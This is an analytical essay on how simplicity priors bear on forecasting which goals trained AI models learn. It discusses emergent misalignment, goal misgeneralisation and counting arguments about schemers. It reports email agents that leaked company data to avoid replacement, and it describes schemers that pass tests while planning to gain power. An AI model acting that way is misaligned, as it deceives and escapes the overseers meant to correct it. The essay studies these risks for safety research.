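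The description lengths also depend on the learner. According to a footnote in the study, a learning algorithm can contain "arbitrary prior knowledge about the task", which changes a rule's description length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the related point that the length of a prequential code depends on the learning algorithm but includes no separate penalty for complexity, because nobody transmits the model.

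The networks in the digit experiment show how different such a language can be from ours. They were fully connected, so they started with no information about which pixels were adjacent. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would have left the description lengths the same on average, although no person could have recognised the digits. The rearranged digits would have been much harder to learn for a network that processes small patches of an image. Whether shape is a simple cue therefore depends on the type of network, and the forecasts work because they use the language of the network whose behaviour they predict.

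Applying the method to the coin game would be harder. Extra levels with the coin on the right never favour the longer rule, so the theory predicts that the agent will learn the shorter one. But to measure the two lengths in the same way, a developer would need levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end, and could simply add those levels to the training set.

### What pretraining makes cheap to express

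Developers *pretrain* a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on a small dataset for a particular purpose. When fine-tuning starts, the model already represents many features of text, some of which are easier to use than others. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* suggests that pretraining shortens the descriptions of rules that use what the model has already learned. If so, the description language that matters for a fine-tuned model is the pretrained model's, not that of a network with random weights.

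Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested this idea on GPT-2, a small early language model. They rewarded it for continuing a film review positively when the prompt contained a certain cue, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and negatively when it didn't. During training, a second, irrelevant cue, such as the word "review" before the rating, appeared in the same prompts as the first. The researchers had first measured how many bits it took to describe each cue, using classifiers that learned to detect the cue with the pretrained model. When they later tested the model on prompts where the two cues no longer always appeared together, it earned more reward the shorter the intended cue's description was relative to the irrelevant cue's.

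They also varied how often the irrelevant cue appeared alone in training. When the intended cue was the easiest one to detect, the model learned to ignore the irrelevant cue without any of these prompts. For three harder cues, these prompts had to make up 1, 5 and 50 percent of the training set.

However, the results were mixed for prompts that contained only the intended cue. In most of the tasks, the model was shown that the irrelevant cue was not enough by itself, but it did not learn from this that the intended cue was enough. One explanation is that the rule "be positive only if both cues are present" also fits all those training prompts. This rule is longer in English than "be positive if the rating is high", but a model that already responds to both cues might need only a small change to learn it. Cruz and colleagues had compared the lengths of the two cues, not of every rule that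 combines them.

In a later experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*) changed the model's earlier training instead of measuring it. They tested which value a model would learn from preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The preferences fitted a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, and a taste in cheese with no wider meaning. Before the cheese training, the researchers trained two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on different sets of synthetic documents. One set explained the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values.

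Both copies then received the same cheese data. The first came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second became more pro-American in its political opinions. Copies that had read the documents but not received the cheese training showed these values less strongly, so the documents alone don't explain the result.

The documents may have made one value shorter to describe than the other by linking a taste for cream cheese to something the model could already represent. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* similarly suggests that, for values common in pretraining text, the model might only have to learn a "pointer" to something it already represents in detail. This resembles Ebtekar and colleagues' idea that a short pointer makes information accessible. But Li, Wichers and colleagues didn't measure the description length of either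 value before the cheese training, so describing their result in terms of simplicity is an interpretation.

The same researchers found similar effects when they tested models as email agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent it by harmful means, such as leaking company data. Training on documents that explained how the model should behave, then fine-tuning on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included reasoning, without the documents, reduced it only to 48 and 14 percent. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI systems. Models that had seen more text about well-behaved AI scored better on tests of alignment, and some of the improvement remained after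 later training.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a larger experiment that found a much weaker effect. OpenAI trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents from the *Alignment Pretraining* dataset. One copy was trained on stories and articles in which AI systems chose the good action, another on ones in which they chose the bad action, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on the good examples did best and the copy trained on the bad examples did worst. In more realistic conversations and tasks, these two copies behaved similarly overall, and on one test the copy trained on the bad examples did better.

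A difference in the later training data may explain this. In the cheese experiment, that data was consistent with each of the values the documents described, so the documents could affect which one the model learned. The later training in the OpenAI experiment was mostly mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, and included no examples of good or bad conduct that the documents could help the model interpret. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever a model reads first will determine the goals it learns later.

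### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by praising dictators. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that in the original study, 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 percent of answers to a larger set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the fine-tuning data presented the same code as material for a security course. In a related experiment, models that Betley's group trained to use outdated bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

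The training data in these experiments fits both a narrow rule and a general one. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything. The general rule is shorter in English because it has no condition. But the model starts out giving good advice, so the narrow rule requires a smaller change in its behaviour. Someone predicting the outcome from simplicity could therefore have argued for either rule. Betley's team discovered the effect by accident.

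Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Neel Nanda and a colleague later compared the two solutions. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise the finding that the general solution was much easier to reach, as judged by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the model, measured by the norm of the added weights, achieves a low training loss, and stable if the loss stays low when those weights are perturbed. These measurements give a definite meaning to the claim that the general rule is "simpler", but the researchers made them after they knew which rule models usually learn. The size of a change in weights also depends on how the network encodes its features, as it did for the model that measured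 water in litres or decilitres.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice many times, changing how the step size varied during training. They hoped to find a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but behaved better on other subjects. On their largest sets of questions, the biggest improvement of this kind was between about 1.5 and 4 points on a scale of 100. Runs that fitted the financial advice better generally behaved worse on other subjects. So ordinary training doesn't easily produce the narrow rule. But Zhang and colleagues point out that all their runs may have reached the same solution, in which case they had no narrow one to compare it with.

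Nadaf asked whether the general rule uses something the model had before fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences formed a similar pattern for four unrelated subjects. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this pattern from its activity, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. When he added the pattern to a model that had received no bad advice, up to 45.4 percent of its answers were misaligned.

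This is strong evidence, though from a single model, that broad misbehaviour can use an existing representation of a reckless speaker. Such a representation would make the general rule easy to express. However, removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that a model without this representation would learn the narrow rule instead. The pattern may also have come from the training that turned the pretrained model into an assistant, rather than from pretraining.

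One of Nadaf's predictions failed. If the general change were easy because it barely affected the original loss, that loss should have been unusually flat in the direction of the change. It was about seven times as steep there as in a set of random directions. His models also failed to reproduce the original contrast between the two presentations of insecure code. Those trained on the insecure version gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

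In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted which questions a model would answer more harmfully after fine-tuning, without using a measure of simplicity. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each of 822 questions was from its average representation of the training prompts. After the harmful fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to questions that had been closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship because the researchers averaged the questions in groups and reported the layer of each network that gave the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend.

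They argue that this counts against the idea that the model adopts a generally evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, distance had no consistent relation to how harmful the answers were. They also found no single "misalignment direction" shared by all fine-tuned models. When they took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every narrow dataset teaches the same general rule. It is compatible with Nadaf's main result if fine-tuning draws on an existing representation of recklessness most strongly for questions that resemble the training data.

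Li, Dai and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content. They turned bad medical advice into computer functions that returned the same advice, and turned insecure code into answers to requests for advice. The rate of broad misbehaviour fell by 52.5 percent on average. People who think of the lesson as "give harmful answers" would consider it equally simple in both formats, but the two formats evidently didn't teach the model the same lesson.

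Adding a few random tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of a question could change how harmful the answer was, and the distance measure hardly predicted these changes. A direction that the researchers fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers predicted them better, but a developer can fit it only after the harmful training.

Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers about what a model has learned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. The researchers then found that much of this effect came from a difference in response length in their datasets. Once they removed that difference, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly as an open question.

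## What each justification implies for predicting a model's goals

Until someone tests a model on cases where its possible goals would lead to different behaviour, a forecaster has only its behaviour in training as evidence. If two goals would produce the same behaviour in training, the forecast depends entirely on the prior, and a prior based on description length depends on the language used to describe the goals.

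### A million levels without evidence

Suppose "go right" takes 20 bits in some description language and "reach the coin" takes 25. The prior odds are then 2^(−20) to 2^(−25), or 32 to 1, in favour of "go right".

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both goals predict the agent's behaviour equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at 32 to 1. If there are no other candidates, the forecaster assigns a probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent, to the agent running past a moved coin. In a second language where the two description lengths are reversed, the same behaviour gives a probability of about 3 percent.

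A single level in which the two goals require different actions is stronger evidence of which goal the agent has than any number of levels in which they require the same ones. Suppose the agent does what its goal requires in 99 percent of levels and does the opposite in the rest. The developer puts the coin on the left, and the agent collects it. This outcome is 99 times as probable if the agent's goal is "reach the coin" as it is if the agent has the other goal.

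| What the developer has seen | Odds of "go right" to "reach the coin", first language | The same odds, second language |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 to 1 | 1 to 32 |
| A million levels with the coin on the right | 32 to 1 | 1 to 32 |
| Those levels, and one coin collected on the left | 1 to 3.1 | 1 to 3,168 |
| Those levels, and two coins collected on the left | 1 to 306 | 1 to 313,632 |

Convergence theorems don't help before the coin moves. Forecasters who use the two languages make identical predictions throughout training, so they have already converged by the standard of those theorems, but they disagree completely about the first level with a moved coin. The regret bound still holds. If the agent reliably pursues the coin, a forecaster who used the first language loses only about five bits in total, but she loses all of them on that level. Her error does little harm in a video game,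 but a bound that allows a few errors is not reassuring when the first wrong action could do great harm.

### What training may produce

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in June 2026, proves a result about such ties without measuring any goal's length. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, a chart in which arrows connect chance events, the agent's decisions and the reward. Moving the coin changes the probabilities of some chance events. An agent is *robustly capable* under a set of conditions if it acts optimally under each of them. Two goals *substantially diverge* if, under some condition, every optimal way to pursue one is very poor for the other.

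Suppose that training conditions are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, and that training may produce any agent that is robustly capable under those conditions. Then training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, because an agent that always acts optimally for the wrong goal also acts optimally for the intended goal throughout training.

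The paper's example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would think. These differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the two goals no longer fit the labels equally well, and every robustly capable agent learns the wrong one, which is to report what the engineer would think.

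The definition of ambiguity passes the re-encoding test, because renaming the goals doesn't change which ways of acting are best for them. For the same reason, it can't rank the goals. The theorem establishes that training *may* produce the wrong goal, but doesn't give a probability. Its premise is also only about what is possible, so a real training process could satisfy it and still be so strongly biased toward one goal that it almost never produced the other. To predict that training will *probably* produce the wrong goal, a forecaster needs to know or assume something about that bias.

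The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They do not cover an agent that has no concept of a coin, or one that has concepts people lack.

### Counting schemers

A *schemer* is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The tie is harder to break here than in the coin game, where a developer can move the coin. A schemer that recognises a test will behave well in it, so the test provides no evidence about its goals.

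Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that schemers are the default result of machine learning. He assumes training so varied that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. He compares three kinds of model to people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to obey it. Blaise Pascal follows it because he has a long-term goal and expects punishment if he disobeys.

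There is only one way to be a Christ, because his values must match God's exactly. There are several ways to be a Luther, because Luthers could point to different copies of the Bible, and a huge number of ways to be a Pascal, because almost any long-term desire will do. Hubinger takes this as a first indication that schemers (the Pascals) are simpler, in the sense that it takes fewer bits to pick one out from all possible models.

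This count depends on what we treat as one goal. "Make paperclips" could be a single goal, or a million goals that differ in the preferred shade of paperclip. We could also divide "do what the developers want" into a million versions that differ in what they require in unusual cases. The training data doesn't determine where to stop dividing.

Hubinger's more detailed version compares the lengths of three kinds of model, treating each as a picture of the world, a procedure for making plans and an objective. Christs, Luthers and Pascals need much the same picture and procedure, so they differ mainly in the objective. A Christ must contain a full statement of what the developers want, a Luther must contain a correct pointer to it, and a Pascal needs only the simplest long-term goal. If the developers want something more complicated, the Christ's and Luther's objectives get longer while the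 Pascal's stays the same length.

Hubinger measures length by the code needed to write down the model's algorithm, so this version depends on the choice of programming language. Suppose the shortest objective takes 10 bits for a schemer and 50 bits for a Luther. A prior of 2^(−length) then favours the schemer by 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to 1. A language with a short word for "what the developers want" would favour the Luther instead. Hubinger describes developers as being some number of bits "underwater", and thinks that 10 bits might be easy to make up and 10,000 very hard. He doesn't know the number, but if it is near 10, changing the language could turn the deficit into an advantage.

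Hubinger acknowledges that schemers need more computation, because they have to work out that good behaviour serves their goals. But he doubts that a preference for fast algorithms will prevent scheming. In one experiment he cites, language models just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data. He concludes that real-world data follow a simplicity prior and that developers will move toward learners with a stronger simplicity bias.

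This justification concerns why simple rules predict well, and it doesn't obviously apply to goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that a model's beliefs can be simple because the world is simple, but there are no true goals for a model to discover unless some form of moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) is correct. So even a complete justification of Ockham's razor for beliefs would leave open whether trained models have simple goals.

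### From a count to a probability

Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of the counting argument, in which training will probably produce a schemer because more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training. This assumes that each individual model is about equally likely. Carlsmith compares it to predicting where Bob will eat from the number of restaurants of each kind nearby. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide. If we don't know what he prefers, it is unclear whether to spread our probabilities evenly over restaurants or over cuisines.

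He also shows how selection can favor non-schemers even when schemer-like goals vastly outnumber the others. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step can halve the set of remaining candidates. A preference for non-schemers then needs to be worth only 100 extra steps, and a large training run might have more than a million.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which he calls unprincipled and informal. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. The argument doesn't require equal probabilities, but it still depends on some way to tell a large family of goals from a small one.

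Carlsmith is more sceptical about simplicity than Hubinger is. He notes that code length depends on the reference machine, and that it is unclear when the constant in the invariance theorem matters. He prefers to count the parameters a network uses, since those are a resource that training has to manage. This measures simplicity in the network's own language instead of an arbitrary programming language.

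He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Any capable model already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so its goal only has to point to one of them. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit address is enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters compared with a goal of average length. In a model with a trillion parameters, that is one part in 20 billion.

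Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how a goal's description length affects its probability of emerging from training. If simplicity matters only because spare parameters can improve performance, saving 50 bits makes a negligible difference. If training instead produces each goal with probability 2^(−length), which Carlsmith doesn't assume, the same 50 bits make the simpler goal about 10^15 times as probable. Two forecasters who agree on the language and on the length of every goal in it could therefore assign very different probabilities to schemers.

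The addresses are a description language. Carlsmith imagines a database in which the intended goal is at position 12,634, reward is at position 35,364 and some long-term goals are among the first 100. Specifying one of the early entries would then take a few bits fewer. But the order of the entries depends on how the model learned its concepts. Training may give short addresses to the concepts it makes important, which would shorten the intended goal's address too.

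Taken literally, the simplicity argument also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to have the shortest address, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most accounts of scheming, the schemer's goals are related to its training. If those accounts are right, a model's final goal depends on the path that training takes as well as on the length of the goal's address.

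### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. Counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but the network learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

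Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to outcomes when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. The probability of scheming is one half if we divide them into "schemes" and "doesn't scheme", but may be close to 1 if we list individual goals. They also question whether a model contains a goal that we could count. On their view, training shapes many patterns of behaviour, and people attribute a goal afterwards if it summarises those patterns well.

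They treat the simplicity argument similarly. If a language is efficient, meaning it gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood". We would have to know which goals are likely before choosing such a language.

Their own evidence against scheming also depends on an encoding. They argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But a cue that is subtle in the text of a prompt may be prominent in the network's internal representation. To use this argument, a forecaster has to measure smoothness in the representation the model uses to choose its actions.

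A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post answers that counting and simplicity amount to the same argument if we count programs rather than functions. Among programs of a fixed length, a shorter description leaves more bits free, and any setting of those bits gives another program that does the same thing. For example, 2^80 of all 100-bit programs begin with a given 20-bit description, and 2^75 begin with a given 25-bit one. The shorter description therefore has 32 times as many programs, which matches the odds in the coin game.

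This corrects the count for addition. Suppose a program stores its answers in a table. Each unseen problem multiplies the number of possible tables by 19,999, the number of possible sums, but it also adds about 14.3 bits to each table, which divides the table's weight by 19,999. The tables therefore gain no advantage from being free to give arbitrary answers to new problems. They must still store the 992 known answers, which takes about 14,200 bits, and a program that adds is far shorter in any ordinary language.

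A schemer doesn't have to store the right answers, because it can work them out from what it knows its developers want. So the failure of the overfitting argument does not refute the corrected argument about scheming. That argument depends on whether it takes more bits to make a model plan for the long term and hide its aims, with almost any goal, or to make it pursue the intended goal. The answer varies with the machine that runs the programs. A forecaster also needs a reason to think that training a network resembles choosing a random program for that machine.

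The dispute continued in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post that compares goals to chords of a circle. The probability that a random chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord at a right angle there, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so "at random" has no definite meaning until we specify the method.

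One commenter replied that goals friendly to humans would be rare under almost any method unless someone built in a preference for them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter's argument needs a way to weigh the methods, much as averaging over reference machines needed a way to weigh the machines. The author added that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse may produce legs, but natural selection has produced legs many times.

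The commenter's better reply was that a real training process has a definite method. We could take a huge network with a fixed number format and consider every possible setting of its weights. This removes the arbitrary choice of a list of goals, but developers don't choose evenly among all settings. They start from a particular distribution and then train the network. The author agreed that counts provide some evidence, but thought they provide less evidence when the counting differs more from how developers train models.

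These disagreements lead to very different forecasts. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent, given a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1 percent or less for scheming that arises spontaneously. The estimates have somewhat different conditions, but compared directly, their odds differ by a factor of about 333, or 8.4 bits. A modest change of description language could easily produce a difference of that size.

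### What a forecaster can infer

A forecaster who accepts the sceptic's argument can still rule out any goal that conflicts with the model's behaviour. She has no basis for assigning probabilities to the remaining goals, not even equal ones, because equal probabilities are also a prior. She should therefore reject both "most goals lead to scheming, so this model probably schemes" and "honesty is the simplest rule, so this model is probably honest" unless some fact about training supports them, and she can still look for such facts.

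The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can alter the odds between two hypotheses. If the lengths two machines give the same hypothesis always differ by at most c bits, the gap between the lengths of two hypotheses can change by at most 2c bits. Suppose c is 500. A gap of 14,000 bits between a table and a rule for addition would remain at least 13,000 bits on the other machine, but a gap of 5 bits could become 995 bits in the opposite direction. So if training favours short programs, the theorem supports predicting that a model will learn a pattern instead of memorising a huge table. It doesn't help predict whether a model will learn "be honest" or "be honest until a certain date", because these differ by little more than the length of a date.

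A forecaster can use a justified description language to assign probabilities to a model's possible goals, but she must ask whether that language applies to the network. Goodman's entrenched words come from a history of human predictions that may have had no influence on the network. Lewis's natural properties would matter only if training favoured them. Norton's advice is more useful here because it directs her to facts about networks and their data.

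Under Ebtekar and colleagues' approach, she should separate her own information from the network's. Hers includes what researchers have learned from earlier models, while the network's determines which goals are easy for it to represent. She should base the forecast on her own information and treat the network's as part of what she is forecasting. This limits how much a rival with the same information could expect to beat her in log loss, but it doesn't assure her that "go right" or "reach the coin" is the true goal.

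Kelly's theorem is about which hypothesis a forecaster should hold and when to drop it. If "go right" and "reach the coin" are the only alternatives, the theorem favours neither, and the forecaster can avoid any retraction by waiting for the coin to move. If the question is whether a model will ever betray its developers, one clear betrayal would settle it, but no amount of good behaviour can prove that the model never will. The policy with the fewest retractions is therefore to answer "never" until a betrayal happens.

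That advice is the same whether the probability of betrayal is one in a million or nine in ten, so it should not reassure anyone. A forecaster who follows it will also change her mind only after the harm has occurred.

Statistical learning theory can offer a probability, as long as new cases come from the same source as the tests. Suppose a developer tests a finished model on n cases drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and it passes them all. If its failure rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. After 10,000 successful tests, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. This holds in any description language and for any goal the model might have. (A rate just below that limit would still mean almost 300 failures in a million uses.)

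The guarantee no longer holds if the cases in use come from a different distribution than the tests. This is a much bigger problem for a schemer than for a program that recognises fish. A schemer behaves badly when it has an opportunity that it did not have in the tests, so the tests leave out the cases that matter most.

Measuring a network's bias allows a more direct forecast. A developer could train 100 agents from different random starting weights, always with the coin on the right, and then move the coin. If 97 of them run past it, she can expect about a 97 percent chance that the next agent trained the same way will too. She doesn't have to decide whether "go right" is simpler, or whether a learner ought to prefer it.

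She can also use the result to test a proposed description language. If the lengths are 20 and 25 bits, about 97 of the 100 agents should run past the coin. If only 60 do, the odds are 1.5 to 1, a difference of about 0.6 bits, so the proposed lengths don't describe this network's bias. The forecast assumes that the next training run will resemble the measured ones, and a change in architecture or pretraining could make it wrong. It doesn't need a justification of Ockham's razor, but it does rely on ordinary induction from past runs, which is as open to Goodman's riddle as any other induction.

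This method is harder to use for schemers, because the developer needs a test that they don't recognise as a test. Hubinger recommends giving models apparent opportunities to misbehave, but he expects this to stop working as models get better at spotting such traps. He also expects that retraining a model that falls for one will probably make it more cautious without changing its aims. He therefore gives priority to tools for examining a model's internals. Two models can behave identically throughout training and still differ internally, so a tool that detects the difference can change the odds of scheming even when behaviour provides no evidence. For example, if the tool flags 90 percent of schemers and 9 percent of other models, a flag multiplies the odds that a model is a schemer by ten.
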